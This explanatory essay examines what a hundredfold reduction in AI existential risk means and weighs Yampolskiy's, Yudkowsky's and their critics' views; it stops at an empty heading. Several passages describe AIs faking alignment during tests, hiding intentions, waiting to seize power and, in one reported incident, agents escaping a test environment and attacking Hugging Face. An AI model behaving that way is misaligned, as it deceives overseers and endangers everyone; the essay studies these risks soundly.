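# Reducing AI risk without a guarantee of safety

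## What a hundredfold reduction in risk means

Researchers who study the dangers of AI worry most about existential risk, the chance of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's future. Most of that worry concerns superintelligence, an AI that outperforms all humans at nearly every intellectual task. No such system exists yet. Much of the work on preventing a disaster aims to improve alignment, the degree to which an AI pursues what its developers or users intend. Other work develops safeguards to contain an AI if its alignment fails.

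Some researchers say that even if this work made advanced AI a hundred times safer, most of the problem would remain unsolved. People would have no second attempt if a superintelligence escaped their control, so these researchers think even a small chance of failure is a chance of losing everything, and only a guarantee of safety is enough. Others answer that people use aircraft, reactors and vaccines without such a guarantee, and that lowering the risk of extinction is worthwhile even if some risk remains.

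Part of the disagreement arises because the meaning of "a hundred times safer" depends on the initial risk and on which quantity is divided by a hundred. For someone initially almost certain of disaster, one reading leaves a 1% chance of it and another leaves a 99% chance.

### Baseline, factor and what remains

The baseline risk is the probability of a stated harm, over a stated period, before anyone applies a safety measure. The residual risk is the probability that remains afterwards. The reduction factor is the baseline risk divided by the residual risk, so a hundredfold reduction has a factor of 100.

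A factor on its own carries little information. Take the harm to be the death of all 8 billion people alive. A hundredfold reduction from a baseline of 75% leaves 0.75%, or 60 million expected deaths. From 10% it leaves 0.1%, or 8 million. From one in a million it leaves one in 100 million, or 80. The same factor of 100 can therefore leave an expected toll the size of Italy's population or one that would fit into two coaches. (An expected toll is the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. In each of these cases the real outcome is that everybody dies or nobody does.)

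The other side's strongest figure comes from the same arithmetic. Cutting the risk from 75% to 0.75% saves 5.94 billion lives in expectation, while a hundredfold cut starting from one in a million saves 7,920. People who focus on the 60 million expected deaths that remain and people who focus on the almost 6 billion lives saved are both reading the result correctly.

*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of policy proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses the 75% figure "for the sake of example" as the risk of an irreversible AI takeover if development races ahead at full speed. The group supposes that the race would take a year and a half, starting from an AI that fully automates coding and ending with one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A takeover might not kill everyone, but the 60 million above is calculated as if it would.

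Risk can also be measured in nines of safety, a unit the mathematician Terence Tao proposes in *Nines of Safety* (2021). A 90% chance of avoiding the harm is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Dividing the probability of failure by 100 adds two nines, whatever the starting probability. Tao cautions that the count depends on how many people face the risk and for how long, so three nines for one year do not amount to three nines for a century.

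### Three quantities to divide

So far "hundredfold" has meant dividing a probability. Two other quantities describe the same risk, and people divide those as well.

One measure of risk is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year, which adds up to 0.12, or a probability of about 11%. A probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.386. Unlike a probability, a hazard can exceed 1. In Gan's scenario for a full-speed race, the rate climbs to 1.20 a month at the end, and a month at that rate would bring a 70% chance of catastrophe.

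The other quantity is the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 75% risk has odds of 3 to 1.

For a baseline probability p and a reduction factor k, the residual risk is then:

- p / k, if the factor applies to the probability;
- 1 − (1 − p)^(1/k), if it applies to the cumulative hazard;
- p / (p + k(1 − p)), if it applies to the odds.

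If p is 75% and k is 100, dividing the probability by k leaves a risk of 0.75%. Dividing the hazard by k lowers it from 1.386 to 0.01386, which leaves a risk of 1.4%. Dividing the odds by k lowers them from 3 to 0.03, which leaves a risk of 2.9%. The table repeats the calculation for other baselines.

| Baseline risk | Probability ÷ 100 | Cumulative hazard ÷ 100 | Odds ÷ 100 | Expected deaths among 8 billion (probability ÷ 100) |
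|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 1.0% | 8.8% | 99.0% | 80 million |
| 99% | 0.99% | 4.5% | 49.7% | 79 million |
| 75% | 0.75% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 60 million |
| 10% | 0.100% | 0.105% | 0.111% | 8 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 80 |

The choice hardly matters in the lower rows, because probability, cumulative hazard and odds are nearly equal when the risk is small. A 10% probability, for example, corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.105 and odds of 0.111. The three differ widely near certainty, because a probability cannot rise above 1 while hazards and odds have no upper limit. Going from 75% to 99.99% raises the probability by only a third, but it multiplies the cumulative hazard by 6.6 and the odds by more than 3,300, so much more risk remains after either is divided by 100.

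Dividing the probability of disaster by 100 leaves at most 1%, even if disaster was certain to begin with. Anyone who claims a hundredfold reduction in this sense is therefore claiming that the remaining risk is at most 1%, and a pessimist has good reason to ask how they know.

Whether a safety measure divides the probability of disaster by 100 or the hazard by 100 depends on how it works. If disaster can come only through a single event, one bid for power by one system, and a new safeguard would block such a bid 99 times in 100, the safeguard divides the probability by 100, whatever it was. If the danger is instead a stream of separate chances for disaster, and the safeguard has a 99% chance of stopping each one independently, it divides the hazard by 100. In that case, a baseline probability of 99.99% corresponds to an average of about nine events over the period, any one of which would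 be enough to cause disaster. The safeguard reduces that average to 0.092, which leaves an 8.8% chance that at least one event gets through.

Dividing the odds of disaster by 100 describes a change in someone's beliefs. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is 100 times more likely if a system is safe than if it is deadly divides an observer's odds of disaster by 100. An observer who began 99.99% sure of disaster would still be 99% sure afterward. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses base-10 log odds, which roughly match the number of nines in a probability, so 0.9999 is about 4. Dividing the odds by 100 subtracts 2 from the log odds, which leaves the observer's probability of disaster with about two fewer nines.

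Smaller reductions have the same ambiguity. AI Futures Project supposes that regulation could lower the risk from its estimate of 75% to about 40% by requiring safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. That reduction is a factor of 1.9 in probability, 2.7 in cumulative hazard and 4.5 in odds.

The size of a reduction in risk also depends on the period it covers. In one policy in Gan's paper, a lab spends a year only on safety research, then resumes development while all its spare computing power continues to go to safety. The scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan presents the results as consequences of those judgments, not as estimates. The policy holds the hazard at the end of the race to 0.049 a month, compared with 5.6 with no safety research at all, a cut of more than a hundredfold. Over the whole race,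 the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, a cut of about nine times. The larger cut is for the most dangerous moment and is relative to a world without safety research, whereas the smaller cut is for the whole race and is relative to a lab that does only the safety research it would do anyway.

### How far published baselines differ

Published estimates of the risk from AI run from a few percent to near certainty. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who argues that nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely, is at the top of that range. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (2024), Fridman puts Yampolskiy's figure at "99.99 and many more nines percent". When Fridman asks for the probability that superintelligent AI destroys human civilization, Yampolskiy first asks over what period. Fridman suggests a hundred years,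 and Yampolskiy, without giving a number, replies that controlling such a system for that long is like building a perpetual motion machine. His pessimism also depends on somebody creating a general superintelligence.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in physics for his work on AI, gave a "10% to 20%" chance of human extinction within three decades, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Godfather of AI' shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024). In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", as NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* (2026) reports. He said he once thought in terms of 30 to 50 years, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or fewer, according to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

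The BBC's question came from a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). For other baselines, Gan cites a 25% chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and medians of 5 to 10% from surveys of AI researchers.

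These numbers cover different harms and different periods, so they do not line up as they stand. Assuming a constant hazard rate gives a rough conversion. Hinton's 10 to 20% over thirty years comes to between 0.35% and 0.74% a year. Hubinger's 10% over ten years comes to just over 1% a year, which makes it a darker view than Hinton's of 2024, although the headline number is no higher. A risk of 99.99% over a century comes to about 9% a year. (Whether the hazard would in fact stay constant is a large part of the later dispute about accumulation.)

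All of these estimates are personal judgments. Hubinger's figure is not Anthropic's, as Financial Express (2026) points out, and he rates the risk from today's models as low. Hinton told the BBC that it would be "very foolish" to say 1%, but also that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, objected that the 10 to 20% figure was based on neither science nor research, Hinton answered that he was not predicting anything. According to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (DoNews, 2026), he compared the number to a warning that a car has a 10% chance of rolling over, which is meant to convey that the danger is serious. How far such numbers can be relied on is a hard measurement question.

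The ambiguity in "hundredfold" barely matters for Hinton's and Hubinger's estimates, because every reading reduces a baseline of 10 to 20% to between 0.1% and 0.25%. With Yampolskiy's estimate, the remaining risk depends almost entirely on which reading is used.

### Two senses of "guarantee"

Someone who demands a guarantee of safety may mean that failure must be impossible. The risk would then have to be zero, and dividing a risk above zero by any finite number can't make it zero. In Tao's unit, a guarantee would require infinitely many nines, and he advises people to aim for as many as they can reasonably expect but not to demand an infinite number. Yampolskiy comes close to this sense of a guarantee when he describes the task as writing the most complex software ever on the first try, "with zero bugs", and keeping it bug-free for a century or more.

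The person may instead mean a proved upper limit on the probability of failure, such as a proof that the chance of losing control of a system this decade is below one in a million. Such a guarantee still allows some risk, and the limit need not be strict. Gan counts a cap on the hazard as guaranteed if a rule keeps the hazard within it at every level of safety research productivity that the regulator cannot rule out. The cap in the scenario allows a 4.8% chance of catastrophe in a month, and the policy that meets it leaves an 8% chance over the whole race. An unproved hundredfold cut from a 10% baseline would leave 0.1%, if it were real. A system with a guarantee can therefore be far more dangerous than one without, so anyone who demands a guarantee has to say what probability of failure they would accept.

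A proved limit also holds only if its assumptions do. Gan's guarantee needs a lower bound on the productivity of safety research, and nobody has measured that productivity. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes the general point that an expert's calculated probability of a catastrophe is conditional on the argument being sound. Suppose a proof puts the risk from some AI system at one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the proof is flawed, in which case the risk would be 10%. The total risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the proved limit. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the proof is wrong.

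## The view that superintelligence needs perfect safety

Yampolskiy argues against building superintelligence partly because a safety proof could be mistaken. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence" and answers that it cannot. He deliberately considers the hardest case, an AI that keeps improving itself until it far exceeds human intelligence.

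Yampolskiy argues that to control such a system, people would have to explain its decisions, predict them, and verify both the explanations and the predictions. People can do each of these only to a limited extent, and less well as the system becomes more capable than they are. Whatever they use to verify the system also needs verifying. More work can therefore make an AI safer but never completely safe, which Yampolskiy considers inadequate when a single failure could kill everyone. In September 2026 he returned to his comparison with perpetual motion, telling Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification, that developers would need a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, no matter who tries to corrupt it.

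### Explanation, prediction and testing

In the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), a podcast interview by Lucas Perry, Yampolskiy gave the example of a bank's neural network that might weigh a hundred facts about a loan applicant. A rejected applicant hears only one or two of them, such as a poor credit record. An explanation short enough for a person to follow leaves out most of the decision, and a complete explanation for a network with trillions of connections is too much for anyone to understand.

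Perry objected that parents give their children simplified explanations all the time and still look after them well. Yampolskiy agreed, but replied that whoever relies on such a guardian has given up control. He wants a solution in which humanity comes to no serious harm and keeps the power to undo what an AI has done.

His standard therefore requires more than human survival. In the 2022 paper, Yampolskiy accepts that losing control to an AI does not necessarily mean an existential catastrophe, only that people are no longer in charge. The claim that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone needs a further premise, which he put to Hagens as "a question of time before it decides to do something with us". That premise does not follow from the limits on explanation and prediction.

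Yampolskiy offers a short proof by contradiction that nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. If a person could, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. The proof applies only to exact prediction of what the system will decide. People might still be able to predict that the system will stay within certain bounds, just as someone who could never guess a chess program's next move can still be sure that the move will be legal. Yampolskiy allows that statistical prediction can do better than chance, though he expects it to be weakest for very intelligent systems in unfamiliar situations.

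Testing is also limited, because nobody can list all the ways a system capable of new physics might go wrong. A tool that schedules flights fails in predictable ways, so a tester can check, for instance, that no flight leaves after the date the traveller has to arrive. Yampolskiy said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that tests can reveal a dangerous tendency but cannot rule one out. A system may behave well because it recognises the test (evaluation awareness), or it may change its aims later as it learns more.

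Anyone who verifies a system also needs a standard to check it against. Yampolskiy doubts that a suitable one exists, because people disagree about values and their own values change over a lifetime. This objection is weaker against a minimal requirement that nearly all people share, such as that the system must not kill everyone. Somebody would still have to define that requirement precisely enough to check.

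### What the halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out

Yampolskiy uses two theorems about computer programs to argue that verification has limits. One concerns the halting problem, which is to tell whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. In the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program and every input. Suppose a checker always answered correctly. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist.

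Running a program and watching it does not avoid the problem. Yampolskiy explained in the Future of Life Institute interview that someone who sees nothing bad in ten minutes of watching cannot rule out that the program will decide to kill them after eleven minutes.

Rice's theorem extends Turing's result about whether programs stop to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. Safety is such a property. Yampolskiy reproduces a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that extends the result to harm. For any computation, one can write a program that first carries it out harmlessly and then, if it finishes, injures people. This program is harmful exactly when the computation stops, so a procedure that could always recognise harmful programs would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Yampolskiy told Perry that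 if aliens beamed us the code of a superintelligence, we could not tell whether it was friendly just by looking at it.

Both theorems rule out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program, but some programs can still be verified. A program that only counts to ten, for example, will stop. Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully verify a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe. Engineers can also use a checker that approves a program only if it finds a proof of safety and rejects everything else. Rice's theorem permits this, though the checker will reject some safe programs. Engineers can accept that if they are free to build something else.

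The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar point in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. Engineers can choose what to build. Nobody is asking them to take a finished intelligent machine and work out how to control it, Russell writes, and "If that were the task, we would be toast." Nobody knows whether any design is both superintelligent and verifiably safe, and the two theorems don't settle the question.

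The comparison with perpetual motion is weaker for the same reason. Physicists reject perpetual motion machines because any design would break a law of thermodynamics, but neither theorem rules out every design for a safe superintelligence. In the 2022 paper, Yampolskiy adds impossibility results from other fields, including voting theory and physics, and argues that a solution to the control problem would mean several established results are wrong. He was more guarded on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he described a survey of about 50 such results that "may or may not be relevant to this problem".

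### Systems that grow

Yampolskiy concedes that Russell is right in theory but replies that in practice the first general AI will probably not come from people who design for safety. In 2022 he estimated the odds from conference attendance. A leading machine learning conference drew more than 10,000 people and a safety workshop there drew up to 100, so he inferred that about 1% of researchers worked on safety. Even if they were ten times as productive as their colleagues, he put the chance that they would build the first general AI at 9% at most. He concluded that in the other 91% of cases people would face what amounts to an arbitrary program.

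Workshop attendance is a poor guide to who will build the most advanced AI. A few companies lead the field, and they employ safety researchers, including Hubinger at Anthropic. A system built without regard for safety is also still one particular program, not an arbitrary one in the sense that matters for Rice's theorem, and the theorem does not show that any particular program is impossible to verify.

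Yampolskiy gave a better reply when Fridman raised the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that people build AI and therefore control its risks. He said this was true when engineers wrote an AI system's rules by hand, but today they choose some settings, supply data and computing power, and let the system grow like a plant. After six months of training, he said, it can take them two or three years to work out its basic capabilities.

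Yampolskiy was not discussing Rice's theorem there, but his answer is relevant to it. A trained network lacks the readable structure that helps engineers verify ordinary software, so its developers face something close to the task that Russell was glad to avoid. This is a serious obstacle to proving a large neural network safe, and good evidence that nobody could verify a superintelligence built today. It is weaker evidence that nobody could ever verify one, because the obstacle comes from how companies currently build AI, and other methods might remove it.

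### Who verifies the verifier

Even if developers produced a proof of safety, someone or something would have to check it, and checkers make mistakes. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), Yampolskiy describes an infinite regress in which a program that checks proofs must itself be checked, and the chain typically ends with a single human whose mind nobody can verify. Each further check raises the probability that the proof is correct, but never to 100%. He told Fridman that mathematicians have found errors in proofs that had been accepted for hundreds of years.

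Using AI to verify a superintelligence leads to a catch-22, because people would want a verifier at least as capable as the superintelligence, and they would first have to know that the verifier was safe. Perry suggested getting around this with a series of AIs, each of which helps keep the next, slightly more capable one aligned. Yampolskiy called this "a great proposal" and was happy that people were working on it, but he objected that every added step is another opportunity for error.

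*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) goes further and derives the regress from Rice's theorem. On this account, adding supervisors only moves the point where certainty ends, because the top supervisor in any finite tower is always uncertified. An overseer weaker than the system it checks also has a blind spot, which contains at least one change the system could make to itself that would violate the safety requirement. But the system will not necessarily find or make that change. And because the argument rests on Rice's theorem, it seems to apply to supervisors that must handle every possible self-modification, but not necessarily to those overseeing systems whose developers restrict how they can change.

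Few people would dispute that verification falls short of certainty. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that some colleagues respond to his work by saying everyone knows there is no safe software. But additional checks can reduce the doubt. If one check misses a fatal flaw 1% of the time, and a second, fully independent check also misses it 1% of the time, both miss it once in 10,000. Real checks tend to miss some of the same flaws, so the gain would be smaller. The regress therefore rules out a guarantee that failure is impossible, but not an upper limit on the probability of failure that allows for errors in the proof.

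### Why very high confidence does not satisfy him

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Perry raised the objection that an impossibility result might show only that nobody can be 100% sure what a system will do. People might still have "very, very high degrees of certainty", he said, and he asked why that would not be enough. Yampolskiy answered that a system that makes a billion decisions a minute will fail on its first day even if it is nearly always right. In ordinary cybersecurity, he said, someone who loses a credit card number gets a new one, but that standard is not acceptable if all of humanity can be lost.

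Three years later he gave Fridman a similar answer. He said verification might reach 99.9%, and more resources could bring it closer to 100%. But if a system makes a billion decisions a second and people use it for a hundred years, he said, they will still run into a problem.

This answer treats confidence in a system as if it were the system's error rate. Someone who is 99.9% confident in a design thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that it contains a fatal flaw. That risk doesn't grow as the system makes more decisions, because a design without such a flaw can run for a century without disaster. But if the system makes an average of one error per thousand decisions, more decisions bring more errors. How quickly the danger then grows depends on how the errors are related, which is part of the dispute about accumulation.

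Most errors are also survivable. Perry made this point later in the interview when he said that it matters a great deal whether the rare failures are catastrophic, and Yampolskiy only murmured assent. When Perry pressed him on the difference between the impossible and the extremely improbable, Yampolskiy was conciliatory, saying that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which limits what mathematicians can prove, did not stop them from proving things. If something can't be done with complete certainty, he said, "maybe we can do it with less accuracy", and knowing the limits at least saves effort on dead ends.

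Perry then asked whether Yampolskiy meant that control cannot be guaranteed or that people could have no confidence in it at all. Yampolskiy responded by distinguishing two kinds of control. He said an AI that follows direct orders is dangerous because orders can be careless. For example, a self-driving car told to stop might brake in the middle of a highway. An AI that acts as an ideal adviser, doing what it judges best for people, might keep them safe, but they would no longer be in charge. This explains why he finds both kinds unsatisfactory, but not how much confidence people could have in either.

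Yampolskiy's view of narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, offers a better answer to Perry. A system that folds proteins does not need to drive cars or play chess, and he thinks narrow systems could deliver most of the benefits people hope for. If he is right, general superintelligence would add relatively little while putting everyone at risk, and even a small chance of catastrophe would not be worth taking. This argument doesn't rely on a theorem about programs, and it applies to a one-off risk as well as to one that grows over time. But it depends on how much narrow systems can do, and it assumes that people can stop at narrow systems. Someone who expects a rival to build superintelligence anyway has to compare a safer version with a more dangerous one.

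### Safer AI, Russian roulette and a ban

Yampolskiy himself said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that any work on safety "right now seems like a good idea", because development is not slowing down. He also grants that engineers can test narrow AI and verify small, deterministic programs of the kind they would want in satellites and nuclear power plants. In the 2022 paper he describes a compromise in which people give up some capability for more control, and says that the resulting system could be very beneficial and "present only a limited degree of risk". That is hard to reconcile with his statement in the same paper that for existential impacts "there is no such thing as partial safety".

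On The Great Simplification, Hagens and Yampolskiy discussed precautions such as denying a system direct access to hardware and limiting who can interact with it. When Hagens suggested that "safer" was like "half pregnant", Yampolskiy replied, "It buys you time". Yampolskiy expects a sufficiently advanced AI to get past such precautions eventually, and he took the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face as confirmation. The incident shows that these barriers can fail against systems well short of superintelligence, but it doesn't show that every barrier must fail.

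Yampolskiy (2023) and his co-author, the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt, accept in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* that "safer AI is better than unfettered AI", but they write that it still amounts to Russian roulette with "a live round in almost every chamber". Five rounds in a six-chamber revolver give an 83% risk of death. Cutting that risk a hundredfold would leave 0.83%, about a twentieth of the risk from a single round. The comparison therefore describes safety work that achieves very little, and it isn't an argument against a real hundredfold reduction. To reject that as well, Yampolskiy has to rely on the claim that any remaining risk to everyone is too much.

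His estimate of the risk does not help to distinguish these objections. He told Hagens that the figure of 99% "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence", and its nines do not correspond to any measured property of a model. Dividing his 99.99% by a hundred, as in the earlier table, treats a judgment as a measurement.

That verdict explains why he wants a ban even though safety work gains time. If control is impossible, more time won't make it possible. His demand has hardened over the years. The 2023 essay called for a pause. In 2024 he told Fridman that the pause should last until developers have the capabilities that control requires, such as explaining a system fully and predicting its steps. The pause would become a permanent ban if they never got there. By September 2026 he was telling Hagens that "a pause is not enough" and that nobody should ever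 create general superintelligence. People who doubt his impossibility argument could still support the conditional pause, but to support the permanent ban they would need some other reason to think superintelligence is never worth the risk.

Yampolskiy also places the burden of proof on developers. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that makers of cars and drugs have to show that their products are safe, whereas AI companies deploy what they like and leave their critics to explain how it could kill everyone. He wants the companies to explain why a system "definitely cannot mess up". Drug regulators don't require that much certainty, and they approve medicines with known and sometimes fatal side effects if trials show that the benefits outweigh the harm. The comparison is a good reason to make developers produce evidence of safety, but it doesn't justify requiring certainty.

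In the 2022 paper, Yampolskiy applies the same rule to researchers who believe that the control problem is solvable, since none of them has proved it. Claims of impossibility need proof too, and he quotes a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, which a single counterexample would refute. Neither side has a proof, so a more modest position that Yampolskiy took with Perry in 2021 is easier to defend. They argued that if there is some probability that control is impossible, "we should look at other options".

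## The view that partly aligned AI is still likely to be fatal

Yudkowsky also wants nobody to build superintelligence, but he does not ask for perfect safety. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in 2025 he and its president, Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online supplement, they answer "No" to the question *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* They accept that people who knew what they were doing could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error and still get an excellent outcome. But they deny that a partly or even mostly aligned AI would bring a partly or mostly good future.

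In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, as long as it could carry out a "pivotal" task, one that would end the danger from other AI projects. Yampolskiy would reject such a system, but Yudkowsky would take it because he thinks present methods will almost certainly kill everyone. MIRI's *The Problem* gives a probability of extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments act aggressively and soon. Yudkowsky's pessimism is therefore a claim about what current methods can achieve, and evidence could in principle overturn it.

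### What 95% good behaviour leaves open

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time. They warn against concluding that it is 95% nice and would leave humanity a decent share of the world's resources. They write that alignment is not a single scale and that an AI can behave well for reasons that won't last.

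An AI may behave well only because doing so suits its goals. MIRI points out that it can give the approved answers on an ethics test without holding the values behind them. Training also shapes visible behaviour, so the system may end up pursuing something that merely accompanied good behaviour during training. MIRI compares this with the human taste for sugar and fat, which led people to nourishing food until they learned to make junk food. An AI that had learned a similar substitute for its developers' wishes might behave well until it had the power to pursue that substitute directly.

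An average also doesn't show which decisions go wrong. Suppose an AI makes a million decisions, and in one of them it could seize power with nobody able to stop it. If it takes that chance and behaves perfectly otherwise, everyone may die even though 99.9999% of its decisions were good. Raising the share of good decisions from 95% to 99.95% would cut bad decisions a hundredfold, but it would not help unless it changed that one decision.

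An AI that held some human values could still be dangerous. MIRI expects that a superintelligence given only some of humanity's goals would trample on the others. For example, an AI that valued people's health but not their freedom might keep everyone healthy in permanent confinement.

But the people in that example are still alive, so the step from "partly aligned" to "fatal" needs more support. A superintelligence would control so much that even slight concern for people might lead it to spare them. Humans care a little about what weaker animals want, even when those animals can offer them nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could acquire many slightly human-like preferences, most of which would not give humanity a slightly nice future. For example, an AI might enjoy human conversation but have no interest in the welfare of actual humans. Nobody knows how likely training is to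 produce the kind of slight concern that would keep people alive.

### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares base most of their case on a testing problem, which they describe in *A Closer Look at Before and After*. Developers have to align an AI before it is able to kill everyone or resist correction, and the alignment has to hold after it gains that ability. Developers can learn from failed tests only before that point, because a failure afterward leaves nobody to try again.

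One argument for this view imagines that somebody wants to make a co-worker, Bob, dictator of the country. A trial as mock dictator of a town would reveal little, because the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out. Bob has no real opportunity to turn the army on parliament until he commands the army. An honest Bob would behave well in the trial, and so would a dishonest Bob with enough patience. If an honest Bob always passes and a dishonest one passes 95% of the time, passing raises the odds that he is honest by only about 5%.

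Developers could try to trick a weak AI into believing it is able to take over, then train it not to try. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this works only on AIs gullible enough to believe it. An AI that has built its own weapon or escape route and understands it in detail is in a different situation from one that has only heard about a weapon from its operators.

Developers could also try to work out how the AI thinks, predict its state of mind when it had a real opportunity, and reproduce something similar in the laboratory. But the prediction would depend on a theory that nobody had tested in the conditions that matter. The AI's mind might change a great deal as it became superintelligent, and any successor it designed might work differently internally. Having several superintelligences police one another would not avoid the problem, because people would get only one attempt at that too.

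To illustrate how a well-tested theory can fail, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who will give Earth great wealth if it completes an interstellar delivery and destroy it if it fails. Scientists who had just discovered Newtonian mechanics would have had a great deal of evidence for it. Their delivery would still have failed, because Newton's theory breaks down near the speed of light. The only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury.

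The example shows that this kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is. Engineers have also used Newtonian mechanics to send probes to other planets, far outside the conditions in which Newton's contemporaries could test it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try. They say such engineers had strong predictive theories, whereas AI developers grow systems they barely understand.

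If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a hundredfold reduction in measured risk could reduce the total risk far less, because researchers can measure risk directly only in AIs too weak to be fatal. Suppose there is a 30% chance that safety methods stop working once an AI can take over, in which case everyone dies. Suppose also that if the methods keep working, the risk is the same as researchers measured earlier. Cutting the measured risk from 10% to 0.1% then lowers the total risk from 37% to about 30%, a factor of only 1.2. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the chance that the methods stop working much higher than 30%, and their critics would put it lower. Whether a safety gain carries over from one model to the next is partly an empirical question.

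### Whether gradual progress gives more than one chance

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano thinks there is a good chance that AI will permanently disempower humanity, and he agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he says Yudkowsky often confuses this requirement with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot from small-scale models of alignment failures, and he thinks they can also study in advance how an AI might pretend to be aligned.

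He expects those lessons to carry over because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. Training rewards impressive results, so it would weed out an AI that hid its abilities. People would therefore see slightly weaker versions of a dangerous ability first. AI could also speed up alignment research before any AI could overpower humanity. *Continuity assumptions*, an essay on the same dispute, adds that gradual progress would produce AIs that attempt deception but do it badly, and researchers could study them.

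Christiano thinks the lack of a second try is mainly a problem for institutions. Companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that their argument doesn't depend on how fast AI progresses. They have no confident view on whether AI will plateau on the way to superintelligence, and the AI that causes the catastrophe in their book's fictional scenario is not far beyond human ability. Slow progress would give researchers more time to study weak AIs, but many differences would remain between those AIs and the first one strong enough to be fatal.

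The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who also works on alignment, argued for gradual progress in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). In his version of the Bob example, many generations of Bob rise from intern to manager and perhaps to mayor. The danger would stay hidden only if every generation concealed its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks, which Barak finds very unlikely. If disaster comes, he expects that people will have missed many chances to prevent it.

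One commenter on Barak's review replied, "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." An AI's ability can grow smoothly while its behaviour changes abruptly. For example, it might do nothing while a takeover has a 50% chance of success, then act when the chance reaches 95%.

Another commenter described how deception could keep researchers from learning step by step. Suppose AIs above a certain level of ability can reliably hide their intentions, but takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then only study the intentions of AIs too weak to hide them, although their methods would have to work on all the stronger ones. This scenario requires AIs that are content to let a later model take over instead. An AI that expected to be replaced by a successor with different goals might attempt a takeover with a 10% chance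 of success, and a failed attempt would warn people.

Some people have moved towards Barak's view. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the expectation that developers must get alignment right the first time has been waning. The article quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks people can fail many times and learn from it, because progress has been very smooth and no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. But this smooth progress has been with systems that people could still check. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* notes that humans could understand the work of the models of its time by reviewing it directly.

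Gradual progress helps if early failures resemble one that could be fatal and if developers respond to them properly. Neither is assured, but both are possible, so near certainty of disaster is hard to justify. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that an AI takeover is plausible, but that Yudkowsky's argument that it is more than 98% likely is unconvincing.

### The S-shaped success curve

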